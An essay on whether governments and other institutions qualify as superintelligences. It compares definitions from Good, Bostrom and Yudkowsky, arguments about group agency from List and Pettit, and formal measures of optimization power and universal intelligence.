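# Whether a government can count as a superintelligence, and what the definition should exclude

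## The dispute and the definitions behind it

Superintelligence usually means an intelligence far above that of the best humans in practically every field of thought. Most of the literature on it concerns whether artificial intelligence (AI) will reach that level, how soon, and what would happen to everyone else. A smaller debate is about whether human institutions already qualify. Some writers conclude that superintelligences have existed for centuries, because governments, bureaucracies and large companies do things that no single person can. Others answer that this use makes the word meaningless, and want to keep it for something far more capable than any institution in history.

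An exchange of comments on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, opens with one commenter's claim that superintelligence, as they use the word, is "very different from a government". The commenter says that a government cannot design nanotechnology, and that it consists of humans, who value human things. Nanotechnology here has a narrower sense than in industry and refers to machines built to atomic precision, especially ones that can copy themselves. The first point is about ability and the second is about aims, and one can change without the other, since a government could become monstrous without becoming more intelligent.

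The commenter's reply cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Program, which put people on the Moon. People who think that huge top-down engineering projects can sometimes replace trial and error often cite both. Governments led these projects, and neither was the work of one very smart person. The commenter concludes that governments can steer outcomes much better than individuals can, and are "the most powerful optimizers that exist at this time". An optimizer is any process that pushes the world towards a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it thinks. The commenter also objects to the nanotechnology test. Living things already copy themselves using parts of molecular size, and natural selection made them, so natural selection would pass the test, while the most capable groups of humans, even with computers, would fall far short.

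Another participant doubts that governments have failed the test, because none has "meaningfully tried". The United States has a National Nanotechnology Initiative, but the commenter understands that it gives small grants to separate university laboratories, mostly for topics that have little to do with a self-replicating assembler. In a total effort, the commenter argues, the state would build large integrated sites, fund every plausible route in parallel and waive safety procedures and most federal law, as it might if a rival government were close to a working assembler and a weapon to go with it. An elite team with nearly unlimited money and near-future AI tools would do the designing, and the commenter asks whether that team is "the government" or whether the word refers to the elderly leaders and the many people who process paperwork.

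The participants disagree little about facts, and all of them could accept the same history of Apollo. Their dispute is over which feats matter, whether an ability counts before anyone has exercised it, and which people and tools belong to the entity being judged. Apollo is good evidence that a state can steer the world in ways an individual cannot. But it can't show that a state is superintelligent until the definition specifies how far an entity must surpass individuals, and in how many fields.

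### What the standard definitions require

Most people in the dispute rely on definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. His threshold was meant to mark the point at which this "intelligence explosion" could begin. The definition uses a single person as the standard of comparison, and a government might surpass any one person in many activities, but the definition also requires the candidate to be a machine.

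In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from wisdom and social skills to creativity in science. It may run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Bostrom grants that companies and the scientific community perform tasks beyond any individual, but excludes them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

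The claim that companies are not intellects is the weaker reason as it stands, because Bostrom does not explain there what makes something an intellect. He allows that an ensemble of networked computers may qualify, so having many parts cannot be what disqualifies a company. The claim therefore depends on some other difference between networked computers and networked people, and some writers see none. In *How Group Minds Differ*, the economist Robin Hanson treats firms, clubs and governments as "group minds" whose formal structure, the kind shown in an organisation chart, lets them grow much larger than the small bands our ancestors lived in.

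Poor performance in many fields is a better reason because we can check it. This reason holds even though a company can converse perfectly well through a spokesperson, since the spokesperson's quick replies are mostly their own. A shoplifting case in *Superintelligence 5*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, helps show why. If somebody steals chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain, an employee can step in as fast as any human could, but the organisation adds no problem-solving at that moment. Any intelligence it contributed went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, perhaps over months or years.

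In his 2014 book, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Elsewhere in the book he compares it with the "best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes this second version and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague. In *Danger Ahead With AI* (2019), Wilks points out that the definition needs many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. The best minds are harder to beat than "humans", but "many" domains is a much easier requirement than "virtually all". A government that is superb at a dozen broad things and hopeless at a dozen others might therefore be broad enough for the second version but not the first.

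*Superintelligent*, a wiki entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, gives a stricter definition. It grades performance within a single class of problems. "Par-human" performance is about as good as most people's. "Weakly superhuman" performance beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. "Strongly superhuman" performance beats every human by a significant margin, and "optimal" performance leaves no room for improvement. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in all cognitive domains. The allowance for optimal performance covers trivial games such as noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player cannot beat a competent human. Falling short in one domain disqualifies a candidate, so Bostrom's remark about conversation would by itself rule out every institution on Earth.

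### Three forms, and a threshold no present government can meet

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three ways for an intelligence to be "super". The simplest is speed. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a speed superintelligence as able to do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster". In a passage from the book quoted at organism.earth, Bostrom gives the example of a brain simulated in software and running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in seconds and finish a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

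A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, however long they take, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* illustrates this with a thought experiment: ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity from scratch would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it clarifies that Bostrom means a kind of superiority that adding more people does not provide.

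The collective form is the one relevant to governments. Collective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of a group taken as a whole. The parts must have some intelligence or agency of their own, and the intelligence of the whole must depend on it, which excludes a pump even though it has many interacting parts. Companies and states clearly have collective intelligence. AISafety.info gives the example of a corporation designing every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. It adds the condition that the work must break down into many human-sized pieces that people can do in parallel, so even a very large number of programmers could not write an operating system in one minute.

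*Collective superintelligence*, in the same wiki as the entry on speed, gives Bostrom's definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". His example of a system that might qualify is a planet called MegaEarth. If at least one in every ten billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, which implies a population of about seven quadrillion.

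The word "current" in Bostrom's definition excludes today's governments. To qualify, a government would have to vastly outperform every cognitive system that exists today, including itself, which is impossible. (A government that was not a cognitive system would not be a candidate at all.) This exclusion is a stipulation that holds however well states think, so it is a mistake to cite the definition as evidence that governments fall short. Bostrom is open about its being tied to a date, and allows that present-day humanity might count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline", that is, by the standard of the last ice ages. Bostrom also does not rule out organisations permanently. *SRG 4*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, lists improved organisations among the book's paths to superintelligence, alongside AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement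 and brain-computer interfaces.

One member of the reading group found this strange. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. A threshold that changes over time and differs between kinds of thing seems unable to mark that level. Another member replied that Bostrom cares mainly about a scenario in which something other than humanity comes to outperform the whole human race and no rival can stop it. On this view, Wal-Mart and South Korea have more generality and more power to steer outcomes than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincible or to improve itself explosively, and that matters more for Bostrom's purposes than whether they are called superintelligences. This reading of the book is plausible and explains the stipulation, but it does not quite justify it, because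 a definition could mention explosive self-improvement directly if that is the real concern.

### Why the word is worth arguing over

The dispute is about more than words, because people claim that superintelligence as such would be dangerous, that humans would lose control of it and that the law should restrain it. Those claims then apply to whatever is called a superintelligence. A LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argues that many organisations have "supra-human intelligence" and actively work to increase it, for instance by hiring analysts and buying analytic software. If we accept the usual premises about superintelligent machines, we should also worry about any such organisation whose motives are sufficiently unlike a human being's. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* likewise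 looks to human groups for evidence of what intelligence above the individual level is like.

Calling both governments and AI superintelligent can also be reassuring. Joscha Bach argued in 2010 that corporations, administrative bodies, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than individual people, and that human-level AI would add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. If he is right, humanity has long lived with superintelligences and survived. But both the alarm and the reassurance assume that governments and AI have the relevant abilities in common, which the shared name does not establish. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the ability to design one's own successor, and we would have to examine ministries to find out whether they have anything like it.

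The definition matters for regulation. In early 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, debated a moratorium on superintelligence, which was presumably not meant to cover institutions such as the Treasury. A legal text needs wording that covers the intended machines and excludes existing institutions, which is harder when the people building the machines compare them to institutions. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever for the AI company OpenAI, describes future systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. If matching a corporation's output were enough to count as superintelligence, the corporation could reasonably be said to qualify already. There is a similar dispute over the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the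 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. One LessWrong author insisted that it would not be a superintelligence, but admitted that the definition in the author's own post did not conclusively rule it out.

### The choices a judge has to make

Anyone who rules on a case or drafts a definition for others to apply has to make several decisions. It is best to make them in order, because an early answer can make a later decision unnecessary.

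1. Identify the candidate. A government may be a single agent with aims of its own or a crowd of officials under one letterhead, and its contractors, laboratories and software may or may not belong to it.
2. Choose a scale, and choose a comparator, meaning the person or group that the candidate has to outperform. Good's comparator was any one man, while Bostrom's collective threshold brings in every system now in existence.
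3. Find out whether groups really think better than their best members, or only get through more work at once.
4. Score the government on each property separately, because it may do well on breadth and badly on speed.
5. Decide whether to demand a specific feat, such as designing nanotechnology, and whether to credit an ability that nobody has yet tried to use.
6. Run the definition on natural selection, which produces intricate designs without thinking.
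7. Decide whether dangerousness, or a lack of human values, is part of being superintelligent or a separate matter.
8. Write the definition down and try it on hard cases, large teams of AI agents among them.

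## Deciding whether a government is one agent, and where it ends

A government is made up of many people, so if a definition of superintelligence applies only to "an intellect", we have to decide whether those people count as one. The idea that they do is much older than computing. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes describes the state as "an Artificiall Man" that people build for their own protection. He sees no reason to deny that a watch has an artificial life, since it moves itself by springs and wheels, and a heart is only a spring and joints are only wheels. In the artificial man, sovereignty is the soul, magistrates are the joints, counsellors are the memory, and laws are "an artificiall Reason and Will". Hobbes says this artificial man is bigger and stronger than a natural one, but he doesn't say it is more intelligent.

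The modern version of the claim replaces the anatomy with a test of what a system does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. The test doesn't require neurons, and List accepts companies, courts and whole states as group agents, meaning groups organised to form judgements and pursue aims of their own. He suggests thinking of them as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

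List's main argument is that social scientists need group agents in their explanations. Economists model firms as rational profit-maximisers, and international relations theorists often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we cannot explain what an entity does without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property. Physicists have a similar reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only some groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and when workers go on strike together, List still regards the individual workers as the agents.

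Thomas DeWitt makes a bolder claim in *The other superintelligence*. DeWitt cannot think of a reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" that would exclude a human collective, since collectives form goals, make decisions and change the world, and no individual knows all the details of a country's goals. List's definition partly answers this because it excludes the strikers, who are certainly a collective, but DeWitt's challenge still holds for an organised government. DeWitt then concludes that countries are more intelligent than any individual because they contain many individuals. This does not follow, since a jury of twelve can easily be less wise than its wisest member.

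### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

A sceptic can reply that a government's beliefs are just a summary of what the people in it believe. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this position in the 1970s. He held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) answers with what he calls the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle from legal theory.

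Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The judges' opinions are as follows.

| | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
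| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority row is not. Most judges accept each premise, and the two premises together make the defendant liable, yet most judges deny liability. A and C form the majority on causation and B and C form the majority on duty, so only C accepts both premises. The defendant is not liable if the court counts votes on the verdict, but is liable if it counts votes on each premise and deduces the verdict from the results, even though two of the three judges disagree.

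With a third premise, the group can adopt a policy that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three worker-owners deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Each will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has a 2–1 majority. If the group reasons from the premises the majority accepts, it approves the sacrifice anyway. Quinton's account can't describe this group correctly, because it adds up members' support and no member supports the policy.

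Pettit argues that a group cannot escape the problem by voting only on conclusions, because its past decisions become premises for later ones. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another would cut defence to pay for them, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent, but majority votes would commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes. Pettit says a party that let this stand would be a laughing stock and could not pursue any purpose effectively. It therefore has to let earlier commitments settle many later questions, whatever its members now think.

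No ingenious voting rule gets rid of the problem entirely. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat the dilemma as an illustration of a general theorem that they had proved two years earlier. As Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets it out, the theorem concerns groups that vote on logically connected propositions, and it shows that no procedure can do all of the following:

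- accept any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group views
- give every member equal weight
- settle each proposition by looking only at members' views on that proposition, in the same way for all of them.

A group can give up any one of these conditions, but each choice has a drawback. With three propositions, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but the court above would then reach no finding on anything. A group also stays consistent if its members can all be placed along one left–right spectrum, though few groups can count on that. Giving some members more weight also works, but it is undemocratic and wastes what the others know. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last condition, so that the group's views on some questions can determine its view on another,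 even against the wishes of most or all of its members. They conclude that a consistent group must sometimes hold views its members do not. This conclusion applies much better to a legislature or a court than to a dictatorship, which avoids the dilemma because its views are the dictator's.

The dilemma is good evidence that some groups are agents in their own right, but very weak evidence that they are clever. Three judges are enough to produce it, and the resulting group view, which no member holds, may be worse than the members' own views. Pettit grants that groups have no perception or memory of their own, that they deal in yes-or-no judgements instead of degrees of belief, and that they usually form judgements only within the narrow range of their shared purposes. List classes group agents as a special case of AI, but in 2021 he still described AI systems that exceed human capacities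 as "extremely hypothetical", so he evidently did not think that being a state was enough to qualify as one.

### The case that only the members are agents

Bostrom called companies "not intellects" without giving a criterion. On List's account they qualify as agents, because an agent can be made of anything that performs the right functions. Someone who wants "intellect" to require more than this has to say what else it requires.

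A LessWrong commenter argues that organisations don't have goals but their leaders do, and that leaders' goals often conflict with those of their followers and sometimes with the organisation's survival. List's reply to this kind of worry is that a group agent can contain deep disagreements and power struggles, so long as we still need the group's own aims to explain what it does overall. We can check this for a particular institution by looking at what happens when people leave. If a finance ministry still resists new spending after its ministers and most of its officials have changed, their personal goals don't explain the resistance well. If its policy reverses with every new minister, the commenter is right about that ministry.

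Moen's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns what members will do once they understand the procedure. In the court example, Judge A believes that there was no duty of care and wants the defendant to go free. If the court votes on premises and everybody is honest, the defendant loses. But if A pretends to believe that negligence did not cause the harm, that premise fails 2–1 and the defendant wins. A majority of the court, A and C, now believes its official finding on causation is false. This is baffling if we treat the court as a single rational mind, but A's aims explain it easily. Moen argues that no procedure can reliably prevent such voting, and concludes that we explain groups better by dropping the idea of group agency altogether.

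This is a serious problem for small committees whose members can guess each other's votes and care mainly about the result. It seems less serious for a large administration, where most officials have little idea which of their reports will be decisive. Where it happens, it also counts against the group's intelligence, because the group's official answer is wrong even though most of its members privately reach the right one.

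Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, denies that group agents exist. Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how early humans came to hunt together toward a common goal. On this view, when people say that "Russia" is waging a war, there are only individuals who have synchronised their intentions, and science does not need a further entity. List and Pettit agree that everything a group does is done by individuals, but disagree with Spiegel about whether the result of combining individual judgements belongs to a new agent.

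Even if Spiegel is right, we can still compare what the synchronised individuals who built the atomic bomb achieved together to what one person could do, without first deciding whether an extra agent was present. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence allows this because it applies to any "system" of smaller intellects. His older wording, which refers to "an intellect", would require settling the argument about group minds first.

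### What would tell the two views apart

The 2012 LessWrong post *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies* argued that bureaucracies are already "strong AIs", which usually means human-level machine intelligence. The author says a bureaucracy uses human brains as its hardware and guides their decisions towards its own ends, often at the expense of the people inside it. The author thinks it doesn't matter that we can trace every bureaucratic decision to individuals, because in principle we could trace a person's decisions to single neurons.

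A commenter asked what evidence would distinguish a bureaucracy that was a strong AI from one that was not. The author answered that it would have a personality, be able to reflect on itself, and have a kind of team spirit that led it to solve problems in its own way even where another way was better. In reply, one person objected that nothing known to be capable of self-reflection has so far been a strong AI, and that bureaucracies do not meet the basic requirement of being smarter than a human. Another said that corporations run on very simple algorithms that consist mostly of "calls to human black boxes", and a third suspected that most bureaucracies, considered apart from their staff, are "dumber than mice".

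The commenter's question needs two answers because the post claimed both agency and high intelligence. A bureaucracy would show evidence of agency if its past commitments predicted its next decision better than its members' current opinions did, or if it had a stable "personality". Neither would be evidence of high intelligence. For that, we would have to see the bureaucracy solve problems that its best members could not solve on their own.

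A general resemblance between bureaucracies and AI does not help much either, since people can also use it to argue against agency. *AI as Social Technology* compares large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, among other things, to argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Whether a government is conscious does not settle how intelligent it is, because Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence do not require consciousness and many conscious creatures are not very intelligent. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists who accept consciousness in rabbits and in strangely built aliens should accept it in the United States too. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept that conclusion or to doubt materialism. Pettit defends group minds but denies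 that they need collective consciousness.

### Which people and machines to count

If a government can be an agent, we still have to decide who and what belongs to it. This question came up in the LessWrong exchange about nanotechnology, over the elite team that would do the designing. One participant called this a "skunkworks" effort, meaning a small group working outside the normal bureaucracy. Another LessWrong author counts the information technology that an organisation's people use as part of the organisation. Philosophers have also considered such mixtures, and the programme of a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included a talk on whether a mixed human–AI group agent can be blameworthy.

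In a hypothetical case, a government learns that a rival is close to building a self-replicating assembler. The cabinet sets up a secret project, waives the safety rules and funds six approaches in parallel. Four thousand scientists, most of them employed by contractors, work on it with the best design software available. After five years, one of the approaches works.

If we draw the boundary narrowly, the government consists of its ministers and permanent officials. They recognised the threat, chose the aim, found the money and appointed the directors, which no private individual could have done. They did not design the assembler, and most of them could not follow an explanation of it. This fits a remark in the 2012 thread that a creature can have a simple mind and very complex limbs. If we draw the boundary widely, the government includes everybody who works under its direction, along with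 their software, so the same events count as the government designing an assembler.

| | Narrow boundary: ministers and officials | Wide boundary: scientists, contractors and computers as well |
|---|---|---|
| The project succeeds | The government commissioned a design that other people produced | The government designed an assembler |
| The project fails | The government backed a project that other people could not complete | The government tried to design an assembler and could not |

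Either column is defensible if we stick to it, but not if we switch once we know the result. An admirer of the state may count the experts as part of the government when the project succeeds and blame them as outside contractors when it fails. A critic may credit success to a few gifted scientists but treat failure as typical of government. No outcome could then count against either person's opinion. The 2012 commenter made the same complaint about calling bureaucracies strong AIs.

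In 1986 the American space agency NASA's shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off because a component failed in exceptionally cold weather. List notes that NASA's risk assessment had not identified the danger, and that we might view this mainly as a failure of the organisation rather than of individuals. Anyone who credits the Moon landings to the whole organisation, including its engineers and contractors, should also hold that whole organisation responsible for Challenger.

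List says that people make up a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. He draws this distinction for another purpose, but it can help us decide in advance which of a government's helpers count as part of it. Scientists whose findings become the crash project's own are part of the project, whoever pays their salaries, while a firm that sells it steel is only a supplier. By this standard, the wide boundary is the better one for the project.

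If the software could have produced nearly the same design for any competent customer, most of the credit belongs to the software. One LessWrong commenter expects that a corporation would become superintelligent by owning superintelligent computers. In that case, it would be odd to cite the corporation as proof that organisations are superintelligent.

A wide boundary also makes it harder to show that the candidate is a single agent. We can treat a cabinet as one agent because it has shared aims and some way of keeping its decisions consistent. Adding laboratories, contractors and universities increases the total ability but usually reduces that unity. The conference that inspired DeWitt's essay brought together more than 6,500 people, probably backed by hundreds of independent organisations. They were working towards what DeWitt calls "loosely related goals". Together they know far more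 about observing the Earth than any individual does, but it is hard to name a judgement that the whole group has made. To call a government a superintelligent agent, we need one boundary within which it is both unified enough to be an agent and able enough to be superintelligent. A crash project might have that unity and great ability for a few years, but only in the field it was set up to work in.

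## Choosing a scale and someone to compare it with

Once we have settled who and what belongs to a government, deciding whether it is superintelligent still requires a scale of intelligence and someone to compare it with. The same government can look brilliant on one scale and ordinary on another.

### Optimization power

The commenter who called governments "the most powerful optimizers" was talking about optimization power, meaning how strongly something steers outcomes. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure it. We rank all the possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences, then count how many are at least as good as the one it got.

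$$\text{optimization power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

An outcome in the top millionth of outcomes scores about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

To do the count, we have to know which outcomes the optimizer prefers. Hanson commented that if we allow any preferences at all, we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute a preference to a system only when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Governments add another difficulty because majority votes can produce circular preferences. A parliament may prefer a railway to a motorway, a motorway to an airport, and an airport to a railway. It then has no ranking to count from, and Yudkowsky does not regard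 going round such a cycle as optimization.

When a government's aim is clear, its score can be very high. Suppose a government wants 20 million drivers to keep left. Only one of the 2^20,000,000 possible combinations puts every driver on the left, so a one-line law that everybody obeys scores 20 million bits. The score is this high only because we assumed that drivers would otherwise choose at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adds a default distribution, which can represent the odds of each outcome if the optimizer does nothing. Without a law, real drivers would soon settle on one side. If there were a one in four chance of that side being the left, the law would score only 2 bits.

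An unlikely outcome may also be easy to reach. Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes towards it. Under a later post by Yudkowsky, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another commenter gave the example of writing 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings encode a pleasant song, so writing a song scores lower, even though it is much harder than writing the identical digits, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the digits task looks easy only to someone who already sees the trick, and that anyone guessing blindly would find it harder than the song. His reply defends the arithmetic, but it also means a high score is not enough to show intelligence.

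Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked the most important question for governments, which is how Yudkowsky's account distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, since these also let people achieve unlikely goals. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump's power, for example, comes from the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from his brain alone. Yudkowsky accepts that power and intelligence differ. When a commenter complained that on this view a man would become less intelligent if he lost his limbs, Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that if he could still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent. The equivalent test for a government would be to take away its police, taxes and legal authority and see how well it could still steer events.

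### Resource efficiency

Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as efficient optimization and suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, such as time, computation and materials. One commenter noted that unless resources are counted, the "best" method is usually an exhaustive search of every possibility.

$$\text{resource efficiency} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

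Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by computing operations makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but the second is probably much better designed, because bits are logarithms. If each operation were one random guess, a trillion guesses would typically reach about 40 bits and two trillion about 41. So the first mind has done no better than random guessing, while the second has found something about a trillion times rarer than what the first found.

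Hanson preferred a production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work for a whole economy or society. To add up staff, land and computers we need prices, but if the society we are judging sets those prices, using them assumes that it values things sensibly. He called his own division "handwaving" and was prepared to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

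One participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, argued that Yudkowsky's measure, which is in bits, already accounts for computing time and memory. This is true only to the extent that the optimizer cares about the resources it uses. A government that doesn't care about waste would lose no bits by wasting money.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is any game, test or situation that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

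$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
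- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of description, so simple environments count most.
- V is the total reward that we expect the agent to earn in that environment.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this scale because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward before, because that program gets at least some reward in a great many environments.

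They also average over environments to avoid mistaking luck for intelligence. Suppose someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. You learn that "Yes" wins the money, so you say it again at the thirteenth note, not knowing that this time the questioner will shoot you for it. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, even though a dim player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Similarly, a single success or failure is weak evidence about a government's intelligence, because a sensible policy can fail and a foolish one can work.

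Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to build resource limits into a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. It also helps the case for large organisations, because needing thousands of people to match one clever individual would not count against them.

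The formula also favors governments because it does not count response time. The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent takes to reply. A ministry that needed six months to answer each question would get the same score as one that gave the same answers immediately, so Bostrom's complaint that nobody can converse with the scientific community would not matter here.

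But nobody can calculate a government's score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score either. They identify AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build, as the agent with the highest possible score, but they don't say how far above humans superintelligence begins. The idea remains influential, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses it as one of several candidates for a universal definition. For judging governments, the measure is more useful as a reason to test them on many kinds of task than as a way to score them.

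### Which tasks should count

In 2012 Sebastian Benthall, who researches collective intelligence, asked Luke Muehlhauser whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Much like Legg and Hutter, he understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He said a superhuman agent must be at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, including chess, proving theorems, composing music and manipulating people. Companies are better than the median human at some things, such as digging oil wells, but they are not usually the best at music, theorem proving or writing novels.

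Benthall quoted this answer in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* and disagreed with it. He thinks we should consider only the skills relevant to an entity's goals. If composing music is irrelevant to a company's goals, being bad at it should not count against the company. One commenter objected that although organisations may have optimization power, a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains.

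Another commenter answered Benthall with the example of Deep Blue. Chess was its only goal and it had all the skills that goal required, so by Benthall's rule nothing would count against it. Yet nobody considers it generally intelligent, because it could not apply its methods to anything else. Benthall replied that skills take resources to maintain, so a general intelligence with narrow goals would rationally get rid of the ones it didn't need. He asked whether it would then stop being a problem. The commenter said that the ability to learn new skills is what matters. Humans did not evolve with flutes, but they can learn to play them. Benthall answered that an organisation that needed a good flute-player would hire one.

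The Deep Blue objection succeeds against Benthall's rule as he first stated it. If a candidate's own goals decide which skills count, narrower goals make the test easier, and a thermostat passes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's formula still works as a measure with a smaller set of environments, E. But Benthall's rule would give every candidate a different E, so we could not compare their scores. Muehlhauser's list also has a weakness, because it is not obvious why novels should matter in judging a finance ministry. The best solution is for the judge to choose a broad set of tasks in advance and use it for every candidate.

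Benthall's point about hiring is better. An organisation that can recognise which skills it lacks and recruit people who have them is adaptable in a way that Deep Blue was not. But a ministry that hires the country's best flute-player can play the flute only as well as that person. Hiring lets an organisation match the best available human in many fields, which no individual could do. To exceed the best humans, it has to get more out of its recruits than they could achieve alone.

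### Choosing the comparator

Muehlhauser mentioned two possible comparisons when he said that a company would be odd if it beat "the best human or even the median human" at everything. The difference is large, since a competent office could beat the median human at most kinds of paperwork, as could many individuals. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding describes artificial general intelligence as a machine that performs any cognitive task at least as well as "any human". Read strictly, this means the best human at each task.

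Comparing a candidate with the best person in each field is a demanding test, because no one person is the best at everything. The candidate has to beat a chess champion at chess and a great novelist at writing novels. But the test is lenient in one respect, because each champion works alone and the candidate may have thousands of staff.

We can avoid that imbalance by comparing the candidate with the best existing group, such as a rival government, a company or a research institute. We have to exclude the candidate itself from those groups, which Bostrom's collective threshold does not do. All of humanity is the hardest comparator. No government can outdo it, because anything a government achieves is also an achievement of humanity, but an AI could, at least in principle.

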